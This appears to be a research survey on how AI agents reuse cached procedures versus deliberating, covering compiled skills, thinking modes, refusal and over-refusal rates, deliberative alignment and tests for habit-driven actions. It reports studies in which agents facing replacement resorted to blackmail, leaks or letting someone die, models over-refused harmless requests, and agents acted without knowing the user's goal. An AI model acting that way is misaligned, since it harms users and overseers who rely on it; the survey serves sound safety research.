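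Their main method, SkillCache, uses a language model to compile the record of an agent's first completed run of a task into programs, leaving the steps that need judgement in plain language. The compiler replaces details of the request with named values that a later request can fill in. Before storing the result, the system checks that the steps fit together and that the programs build and run from start to finish in a fresh copy of the task. If a program fails later, the model takes over that step and the compiled plan continues from the next one. This happened in 11 of 481 reuses.

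Repeating the same request this way used 81% fewer tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, at about the same score. But the test run uses the values from the original request, so a program that hard-codes one of them can pass. Three of Sonnet's programs had this fault and gave wrong answers when Ni and colleagues changed the input. Most changed requests still worked, and average scores on them were at least as high as with the skill alone.

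The model kept a substantial role. With Sonnet, 178 of 261 compiled tasks consisted entirely of programs, and with Opus only 134 did; the rest still included steps for the model to carry out. Even in the program-only tasks, the model decided whether the compiled version suited the request and supplied its inputs. Ni and colleagues gave each task its matching compiled skill, so they didn't test whether an agent would pick the right one from a large collection.

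Compilation can also correct the live model's mistakes. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 skills for work where following the procedure is part of getting it right. One requires an agent handling health records to check for a legal agreement with an outside company before sending it patient data. Models that read the written skills met only 26% to 54% of the requirements on average, often because they skipped steps or stopped early. When Claude Opus 5 compiled the skills into programs that enforce the steps and their order, all four models tested met 100% of the requirements.

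In the health example, the program can block the transfer until the check has succeeded, but a model still has to judge whether text contains patient data. If the model misses a patient's name, the program will follow the wrong branch. The 100% score therefore measures whether the required steps took place, as judged by GPT-5. The compiler can also misread the skill. Programs compiled by GPT-5.6-Sol omitted 2.5% of the mandatory requirements. The running model would have difficulty restoring a missing exception because the program controls the order of steps.

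### Inspecting, testing and deleting stored procedures

A person can read the working-capital template's few lines and see that it never mentions inventory. A developer can record who or what wrote it, compare it with earlier versions, correct it, and restore the old version if the correction causes problems. Deleting it leaves the other templates unchanged. A habit in a model's weights has no separate entry to read or delete, and changing it can disturb other behaviour, as happened when researchers adjusted the chess network that dropped correct sacrifices.

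These advantages apply only to what is stored. Model weights still determine which template is chosen and how the small planner fills it in, and neither process is as easy to read. Deleting a rule is also incomplete unless the developer knows what it influenced. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests a way to track this. The system can log which rules were in the prompt when it produced each record, and which records went into each new rule. If a rule later proves faulty, developers can use these links to trace everything it may have influenced and set it aside for review.

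When storing a procedure, the most useful check is probably a strict test of its outcome, since approval by a weak judge can do harm. The procedure should also be tested on altered inputs to expose any values copied from the first request. Whoever stores it should record when it applies, including conditions that held during the first run but weren't checked. One run can't reveal all these conditions, so it helps to wait until the procedure has succeeded several times in different circumstances before letting it run unsupervised.

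Before reusing a plan, the agent should check those conditions against the current situation and match each constraint in the request to a step in the plan. It also needs to return to full planning when something doesn't fit, which Zhang and colleagues' cache cannot do. These checks miss any condition that nobody recorded, so the agent can also plan a random share of its cache hits from scratch and compare the results.

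Such audits cost little but are slow to find false matches. On FinanceBench, planning afresh for 5% of cache hits would add about 9 cents to a bill of $1.86. But if one hit in 50 is a false match, an audit of that size would find one only about once in every 1,000 hits and leave 19 of every 20 false matches unexamined. The agent would therefore have to plan afresh every time it is about to do something it can't undo.

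## Does safe conduct depend on whether a model deliberates?

If an agent should make a new plan before any step it can't undo, something has to recognize when the agent has reached one. In current systems, the user, a separate program or the model itself may choose between a fast response and deliberation.

### Who or what chooses to think?

In the simplest arrangement, the user selects thinking or direct mode, and the software adds a matching marker to the prompt. Another option is a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A model can also learn when to think if its training rewards correct answers and penalizes each token. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent trend toward training two separate models from the same base, one for ordinary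 instructions and one for reasoning, so the mode depends on which model is used.

Routers and learned choices need some way to tell when thinking is worthwhile. The standard rule compares the value of a computation with its cost: think further only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. For a single decision, this means thinking when

[p × r − (1 − p) × b] × L > c

Here p is the probability that the fast response is wrong, r is the probability that thinking would correct a wrong response, and b is the probability that thinking would make a right response wrong. L is the loss from a wrong action, and c is the loss from thinking itself.

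Suppose a wrong action costs $10 and thinking costs 10 cents. Thinking corrects half of all wrong responses and spoils one right response in 200. If the fast response is wrong 2% of the time, thinking prevents about 5 cents in losses on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent should act at once. If the fast response is wrong 40% of the time, thinking prevents $1.97 in losses on average, so the agent should think first.

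The weak point is p, because something has to estimate it before deliberation starts, often the same fast system that produced the response. A familiar pattern that leads this system to the wrong action can also make it confident, so it may estimate 2% when the true value is 40%. The rule then works worst where a takeover is most likely. Daw and colleagues' comparison of uncertainties has the same flaw. A separate router doesn't necessarily help. The question about walking or driving to a car wash looks trivial, so a router that judges difficulty by appearance would send it to the fast model.

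Developers can rely less on p by paying more attention to L. In the example, an agent that believes its error rate is 2% should still think whenever a mistake would cost more than about $20. A fixed list of actions that always require deliberation, such as sending money or deleting files, doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The rule also doesn't specify whose loss counts. A user who turns thinking off saves time and perhaps money, but a bad action may harm someone else.

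### Reasoning in direct mode

Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. With thinking off, the model left the space reserved for reasoning empty, but it wrote an average of 4,062 tokens in its visible answer and got 24% right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size without a thinking mode, wrote 1,729 tokens and got 7% right. Another language model checked the answers that three Qwen3 models gave on three tests with thinking off, and classified 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning.

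Some of this was to be expected, because mathematics problems require working and at least one of the prompts instructed the model to reason step by step. A more controlled experiment suggests that training in thinking mode also contributes. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on direct answers and another on a mixture of these and long reasoning. In direct mode on the MATH500 test, the mixed copy wrote 2,971 tokens and got 77% right, while the direct-only copy wrote 430 tokens and got 53% right. On AIME 2024, the mixed copy wrote much less and scored 5%, so the amount of leakage varies with the test.

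Developers can reduce the leakage by training on more data, with a somewhat larger share of direct answers and different questions for each mode. Teaching reasoning before direct answering also helps. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each mode its own copy of part of every layer, and the marker in the prompt selects the copy. On AIME 2024, this cut words such as "wait" and "hmm" in Qwen3-4B's direct answers to 0.35 per answer, from 6.0 with the earlier training method, and raised accuracy in direct mode from 35% to 45%. But the direct answers still averaged 4,101 tokens, long enough to contain a lot of reasoning without those words.

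Comparing the two modes therefore often means comparing more deliberation with less. This may matter more for agents, which can explain their plans at length in visible text before they act, than for refusals, which usually begin in the first few words of a reply.

### Thinking and harmful requests

A safe model has to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Most comparisons of thinking and direct mode measure only whether the model refuses harmful requests, and their results conflict.

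Li and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, was almost perfectly safe on several standard tests, whether it answered directly or thought first. When they tried hard to mislead it, its rate of unsafe responses on one test rose to 35.2% in direct mode but stayed at 0% in thinking mode. Thinking gave most of the models they tested some protection against this kind of manipulation, apparently because the model could notice while reasoning that something was wrong. On ordinary harmful requests, however, thinking mode tended to be less safe than direct mode.

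Part of that difference arises because they classed a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contained harmful content, which gave a model in thinking mode two places to fail. The table gives the unsafe rates on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Direct mode | Thinking mode, answer only | Thinking mode, reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
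| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Scoring only the answers, and not the reasoning, removes about four fifths of the gap between the modes on average. The three Qwen3 models still gave more unsafe answers after thinking, while GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer. The more appropriate measure depends on who can read the reasoning, because harmful instructions in a chain of thought are as useful to a user who can see them as the same instructions in an answer.

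Other work on Qwen3 also found thinking mode less safe. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) scored Qwen3-8B's responses to adversarial questions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer responses. On questions about deception, the model scored 0.90 in direct mode and 0.71 in thinking mode. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested several sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 harmful requests and reports more harmful answers with thinking on at every size, with the largest gap in the largest model.

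*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a less regular pattern. Thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier, the mid-sized ones safer, and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier again. The paper attributes the last result to a strong tendency to help, which led large models to give usable answers even when they had recognized the risk. Both papers found that thinking made the largest model riskier, but their results differ for the mid-sized ones. They used different requests and judges. *SafeRBench* also combines ten measures, including four that describe the reasoning itself and one that gives credit for long, dense responses, so its scores are not directly comparable with a count of harmful answers.

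Counting only harmful answers can also mislead, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured both how often four reasoning models answered harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. They chose difficult harmful requests because the models already handled the standard ones almost perfectly.

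| Model, with thinking on | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |

The models that complied less with harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. Ri and colleagues then sampled 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority outcomes. Thinking changed the outcome for at most 30% of requests. It made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi comply more and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more, but it did not make any of the four better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. In these models, thinking seems to have changed how often they refused more than how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

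Differences in training may explain why the direction varies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation from a larger model, without reinforcement learning of its own. GPT-OSS-20B learned through deliberative alignment to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought. A model that has practised reasoning mainly about how to complete tasks may well use that reasoning to complete a harmful one.

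### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method meant to address two weaknesses in earlier safety training. Models had to respond instantly and to infer the rules from labelled examples. The method teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to apply them before it answers.

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
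2. Give the model requests together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write its reasoning and a reply. A judge model that knows the rules filters the results.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model now has to recall the rules for itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a judge that can see the rules, to improve the way the model uses its reasoning.

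Yu and colleagues' distillation method trains a model on answers without the reasoning that produced them. Deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning but removes the rules, so the model stores the rules in its weights and still reasons about how they apply to each case. OpenAI reports that o1, its reasoning model at the time, resisted malicious requests better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones. Ri and colleagues did not find this improvement on both measures. However, o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning about the rules.

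A more direct test is to train a model this way and then turn its thinking off. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) did this in *SIGMA*, using a related method. Qwen 3.6-27B wrote its own training problems from a document about desired behaviour. The problems came in pairs that differed in one fact that changed the right conduct, such as whether the agent had authorization. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem with the document in view, and the researchers trained it on the best one, including the reasoning.

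The training problems were all single-turn chats, but the effect carried over to agents. In one test, an email agent faces replacement and could resort to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die. The rate of such actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, compared with 11.6% for a version of deliberative alignment trained on simpler prompts. On a test of harmful requests to agents, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while performance on matching harmless tasks stayed the same.

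With thinking off, the trained model's gains were weaker on at least two of the four safety benchmarks, but it still did better than the original. Some of the training's effect had evidently become part of the fast policy, while the rest depended on the model reasoning before it answered. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B handled ordinary harmful requests well in its direct mode but needed thinking to withstand strong manipulation.

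An unsafe response in direct mode is a takeover only if the fast policy displaced deliberation that was available, as when a router or the model itself skipped thinking that would have led to a refusal. If the user had turned thinking off, the model had no chance to deliberate.

### What remains of the base model

Training a model to reason about rules adds a new way of responding without necessarily removing the old one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) looks for traces of the earlier behavior in six small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) that learned safety reasoning from the written reasoning of larger models. After this training, the small models still gave some unsafe answers, often with reasoning that looked much like the larger models'.

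Models that gave an unsafe response could usually have given a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request and found that, for many requests with an unsafe first response, the model responded safely more than half the time. They also compared each trained model with its base, the same model before safety training. On unsafe responses, the two models gave more similar probabilities to each next token than on safe ones, and their internal activations at the end of the response were more alike.

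To use this, they took eight responses to each request and kept the one whose activations least resembled the base model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, while picking a response at random made almost no difference. The method also worked after further reinforcement learning. But it lowered scores on a mathematics test by 7.6% and on a general knowledge test by 11.4%, so moving away from the base model also meant losing some of its useful knowledge.

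Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe answers come from the base model. The results are consistent with an old policy that sometimes still determines the answer, but an answer's resemblance to the base model's output is weak evidence that the old policy produced it. The safety training mainly added refusals and reasoning about rules, so any response that complies with a request will tend to look more like the base model's, whatever produced it. A stronger test would alter the activations associated with the base model's behaviour and check whether the unsafe answers disappear while harmless answers stay the same. The results also may not apply to OpenAI's method, in which a model learns from its own reasoning, because they come from small models that imitate a larger one.

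### Where in the reasoning do models refuse?

If a model reasons about whether to refuse, its decision should be able to change as it reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in four models with 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request, then five replies after each chain. Replies after the same chain mostly agreed, but for some requests, replies differed a great deal between chains. For those requests, what the model wrote in its reasoning affected whether it refused.

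They then took requests where the chain of thought strongly affected whether the model refused or complied, and had the model regenerate the rest of its response after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Of two opening sentences with almost the same meaning, one could lead to refusal every time and the other to compliance nearly every time. Nearly the same openings had similar effects in another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that both models had learned them as triggers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually, as one would expect if the model were weighing the request.

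Ri and colleagues found less sign of deliberation, even in GPT-OSS-20B. A probe could predict whether each of the four models would refuse just as the reasoning began, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Repeated responses from the same point nearly always agreed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought contained a change of stance, such as from refusing to helping. But most of these changes (71% to 92%) had no detectable effect on the outcome, and about three quarters of them came after the outcome was almost certain.

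The early probe may have been detecting how harmful the request looked. Mendi and Bent used a text-only baseline to address this objection, but Ri and colleagues did not report a classifier that was given the words of the request. They compared the probe only with a classifier given the first word of the reasoning, which shows that this word did not reveal the outcome. The probe also scored high within the harmful and harmless sets separately, so it was doing more than telling the two sets apart.

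The choice of requests explains much of the remaining disagreement. Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set of requests, many of which probably have an obvious answer for the model, while Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests where the reasoning made a difference.

Adding safety reminders to the reasoning did not make the reasoning more deliberative. One such method reduced Olmo's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. Changes of stance in its reasoning fell by 61%. The model seems to have continued from the reminder as a new opening, much as the distilled models continued from a particular first sentence.

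### Safety lost in distillation

Distilling a larger model's reasoning can also weaken a model's existing refusals. Li and colleagues found that simple distillation from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning generally made models less safe in both thinking and direct mode. In one test with misleading prompts, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% afterwards, though some models became more resistant to certain prompts. Turning thinking off does not reliably restore the original safety, because distillation changes the weights that both modes use.

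A likely cause is that the training examples included reasoning but too little safe behavior. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 went through safety training with 106,000 labelled prompts. The distilled models were trained on about 800,000 of its outputs, with no documented safety training. If refusals are rare in the examples, a student model can learn how its teacher solves problems without learning when the teacher would refuse.

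Jia and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model was much less safe than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring 0.35 against 0.91 on questions about deception. This gap overstates the effect of distillation alone, because the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that may never have had the safety training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received. Li and colleagues' result for Llama is better evidence because it compares a model with its own starting point.

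Developers can try to restore safety with further training, but this may also make the model refuse more harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method that steers a model toward refusal, collects the safety reasoning the model then writes, and trains the model on that reasoning. When Ri and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

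The source of the examples matters too. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two models on safety reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. A model distilled from R1 improved by 0.39 on their safety scale, while one from a different family improved by only 0.02. Reinforcement learning on the same requests made the distilled model safer and slightly better at competition mathematics, so safety training doesn't have to reduce reasoning ability.

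### Training on reasons and training on cases

Safety training can also fail because it covers the wrong situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that could send emails. In terms of amortization, it had minimized errors over one range of situations and left the model's behaviour largely unconstrained outside that range.

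Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts, similar to the test cases, in which an assistant could have reached its goal unethically but did not. Training on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to consider ethics and rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in each transcript, but it more often explained why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

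Training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of cases like the test. In the advice examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself faced no temptation. The advice data also produced the best overall result on a separate audit covering a wider range of misconduct.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

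Training on cases similar to a test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference.

It is less clear whether learning the reasons improved Claude's fast policy or its deliberation. The training examples had extended thinking turned off, and the explanations appeared in the visible responses. But after training on the advice, Claude could still write out its options and reject blackmail before it acted, and the improvement may have depended on that. Making the model choose an action before it writes anything would show how much of the improvement remains.

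## How can a takeover be detected?

Making a model act before it writes anything shows what its fast policy would do, but a takeover also requires that the deliberation available to the model would have led to a different action. Four tests can each provide part of the evidence for a takeover.

| Test | What researchers do | Sign of a possible takeover | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal change | Change the goal but keep the familiar cues | The agent keeps taking the old action | It learned the wrong goal, missed the change or can't do the new task |
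| Budget change | Allow more or less reasoning before the action | The agent acts differently when it reasons for longer | The longer reasoning introduced a mistake |
| Step removal | Delete or corrupt parts of the written reasoning | The action stays the same | The remaining steps contain the same information |
| Checkpoint comparison | Repeat the other tests on versions of the model saved during training | Any of these signs grows stronger | The fast policy improved, or the test itself became less accurate |

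### Changing the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the goal-change test on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end as before.

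This resembles the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. An action that had reliably brought reward continued after the researchers broke the link between the two.

But the agents may have learned the wrong goal instead of a habit. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Reaching the coin and reaching the far right earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor either goal. An agent whose goal is to reach the far right could plan every jump on the way, and more deliberation would only get it there more reliably, so its cached policy would not have taken over.

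We can't tell from the agents' behaviour which explanation is right. Under the paper's formal definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if pursuing some reward explains the behaviour better than an unoptimized rule does. Langosco and colleagues calculated this only for a small grid world. The CoinRun agents also had no slower mode in which they might have chosen differently.

In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with the reverse ratio, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests. This looks more like a misplaced goal than a fixed routine, because the agent had to find the keys in an unfamiliar maze. However, a cached policy of heading for the nearest key would produce the same behavior.

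A goal-change test also needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its 59.1% score doesn't show that it was usually trying to get the coin.

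More varied training prevents much of the failure. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The narrow range of training levels therefore contributed to the failure, but these results don't distinguish a habit from a wrong goal, because greater variety could correct either.

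An agent may also fail because it can't do the new task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore begins with ordinary capability tests, then changes the environment in ways that keep the task equally difficult. Researchers can also let a language agent reason for longer. If the agent goes to the coin after reasoning at length but runs past it when it has to act immediately, it can evidently recognize the right goal and reach it.

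### Giving a language agent a new task

No one seems to have published a language-model version of the full devaluation test used on rats. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have states that function like good and bad feelings, proposes a similar test but does not run it. Researchers would reward and punish a model's moves through a maze by altering its activations, then reverse the two outcomes and see which one the model pursued after the signals stopped.

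Passing a devaluation test would not prove that a model plans, either. An agent could store how strongly it expects each outcome o to follow an action a, written M(a, o), and combine this with the outcome's current value R(o):

value of a = Σ M(a, o) × R(o)

If the food becomes worthless, R drops and the action immediately loses its value, even though M is cached and the agent hasn't searched ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that this kind of cache, called a successor representation, could explain the earlier devaluation results just as well as planning does. To detect its use, researchers also have to change which outcome the action leads to, which makes M out of date.

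Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on language models, in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took points from recorded tasks and changed only the task description, so that the recorded next action became wrong. For example, the recorded action might select blue on a product page when the new task requires red. They built 458 such cases from simulated housework, science experiments and online shopping, and checked that each new task was still achievable. Then they fine-tuned seven models on ordinary demonstrations and tracked how often each still took the old action. The table shows four of the models.

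| Model | Housework, before and after | Science, before and after | Shopping, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. It had evidently processed the new task, but restating a task is different from planning how to do it. The researchers did not show that longer reasoning would have led the model to put the phone in the safe.

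Part of the increase may also be a less worrying side effect of learning the demonstrated actions in general. Fine-tuning probably makes a model more likely to take the recorded action when that action is right. A fairer measure would compare how often each checkpoint takes the action under the old task and under the new one.

Liu, Lin and colleagues also replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and let the models ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the housework environment. This is weaker evidence, because some actions, such as looking around, are sensible whatever the task. The shopping results are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions there, 920 of them with a written acknowledgement that the user's goal was unknown. Another model classified all 920 as dependent on the missing details.

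### Varying the reasoning budget

Suppose an email agent keeps sending a report that nobody needs. It sends the report in 90% of runs when it has to act at once, in 60% after 500 tokens of reasoning, and in 5% after 5,000. The agent can therefore work out that it should stop. If it could have used 5,000 tokens but acted after 500, its cached policy took over in many of those runs.

A figure of 90% at every budget would be ambiguous. The agent might be unable to work out the right action, it might have a reason to send the report, or its first response might be shaping its reasoning. The last would be the most persistent kind of takeover, and a budget test alone can't identify it. Longer reasoning can also make the action worse, as it did for Qwen3-32B on altered mathematics problems, so researchers need an independent way to determine the right action.

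The shortest reasoning budget must allow no reasoning at all, and turning thinking off is often not enough because models can still reason in their visible answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) handled this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* by starting the response with the marker that introduces an action, so the model had to name an action immediately.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn forced answering into a single score. They stop the reasoning after each of its T tokens and record pₖ, the probability the model gives to its eventual answer after k tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

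CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model already gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 before reasoning and the figure never changes, CIR is zero. As with any answer that never changes, a low score is informative about takeovers only for cases that the model can solve by reasoning.

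### Removing and corrupting steps

A more detailed test is to check which parts of the reasoning the answer depends on. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 models to think step by step on up to six kinds of task, including judging whether a film review is positive and solving grade-school mathematics problems. For each sentence of the reasoning, they showed the model the question and the reasoning without that sentence, and checked whether its answer changed. They usually used several hundred questions per task. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

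| Model | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.2% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.2% | 8.7% |
| o4-mini | 11.7% | 12.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write largely decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning is what makes the steps matter. The o4-mini results, which are central to this conclusion, look unreliable. When given the review and one sentence of its original reasoning, o4-mini repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though random guessing between the two possible answers would match it about half the time. This could have happened if the scoring program counted missing or misread replies as changed answers. The researchers had already corrected one such fault, in which the program misread Claude's answers about news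 topics. The correction reduced the recorded share of deletions that changed Claude's answer from 73% to 3.5%.

An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model didn't use the deleted step. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 as 60 + 42 = 102, then checks it as 120 − 18 = 102. Deleting either calculation leaves the other, so the answer stays the same even if the model used both. The model can also solve the problem again from the question, which is still in its input.

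Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, deleting a step can change the answer at most 1/k of the time. Deletions changed GPT-5.4's answers about reviews only 0.1% of the time, which Basu and Chakraborty say would require an implausible 1,000 routes. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring the rate to zero, as the multiplication example shows.

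Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that most steps in a chain of thought could be removed even when the model needed reasoning to solve the problem. They kept only mathematics problems that a model solved with reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it. They cut each chain of thought at the point where it was enough to produce the answer, then removed steps one at a time for as long as the model could still answer correctly. On average, only 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and test.

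A reader can't easily tell which steps are important and which could be removed. Given the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Probes on the models' own activations reached at least 80%.

Corrupting a reasoning step instead of deleting it tests whether the model follows an error, but the result depends on where the step is. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that steps typically stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. A test that corrupted only the last few steps could therefore make a model seem to ignore its reasoning, even if earlier steps had determined the answer.

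### Repeating the tests during training

A single snapshot of a model can't show drift toward a cached policy, because drift is a change over time. If a model's reasoning has no effect on its actions now, it may never have had any. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) gives a good example using a chess model with latent thoughts. The model produces a latent thought by feeding the activations of its last layer back in as its next input, in place of a written word.

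Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain chess positions and choose moves, then replaced part of the written explanation with four latent thoughts. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal moves and gave larger rewards for better ones. Before and after that stage, Kshirsagar interfered with the latent thoughts in the same ways and counted how many of the model's moves were legal in the same 100 positions.

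| What the model received in place of its thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thoughts, unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| The same average thought for every position | 48% | 58% |
| Random numbers of the same overall size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing | 44% | 57% |
| Padding of the same length | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Kshirsagar's earlier results show that the content of the model's thoughts already made no difference before reinforcement learning. If Kshirsagar had tested only the final model, reinforcement learning might have seemed to have taught it to ignore its thoughts. The thoughts were also nearly identical from one position to the next, both before and after reinforcement learning. The model did, however, become more tolerant of interference. With zeros in place of its thoughts, it kept about 16% of its usual rate of legal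 moves after reinforcement learning, compared with 2% before.

The study can't show a takeover, because there may have been little deliberation to displace. The model found the chess engine's preferred move in only 9% or 10% of positions at every stage. The model also wrote part of its explanation, and the experiment didn't change that part. The result may not carry over to other tasks. Kshirsagar trained only one model, once, and notes that Switch, a similar system for mathematics, lost 9.5 percentage points of accuracy when its latent thoughts were replaced with random numbers.

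Comparisons of models that reason in words give mixed results. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured CIR in Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning on each of 40 tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the trained model made little use of its reasoning, training it to answer directly produced similar gains in accuracy. Much of the decline may therefore reflect a fast policy that had become good enough rather than a takeover.

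*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) checked a model every 50 training steps and found that its answers became more accurate while its written reasoning became less often correct. However, the paper counted reasoning as incorrect if it skipped a step, so the model may just have been writing down fewer steps.

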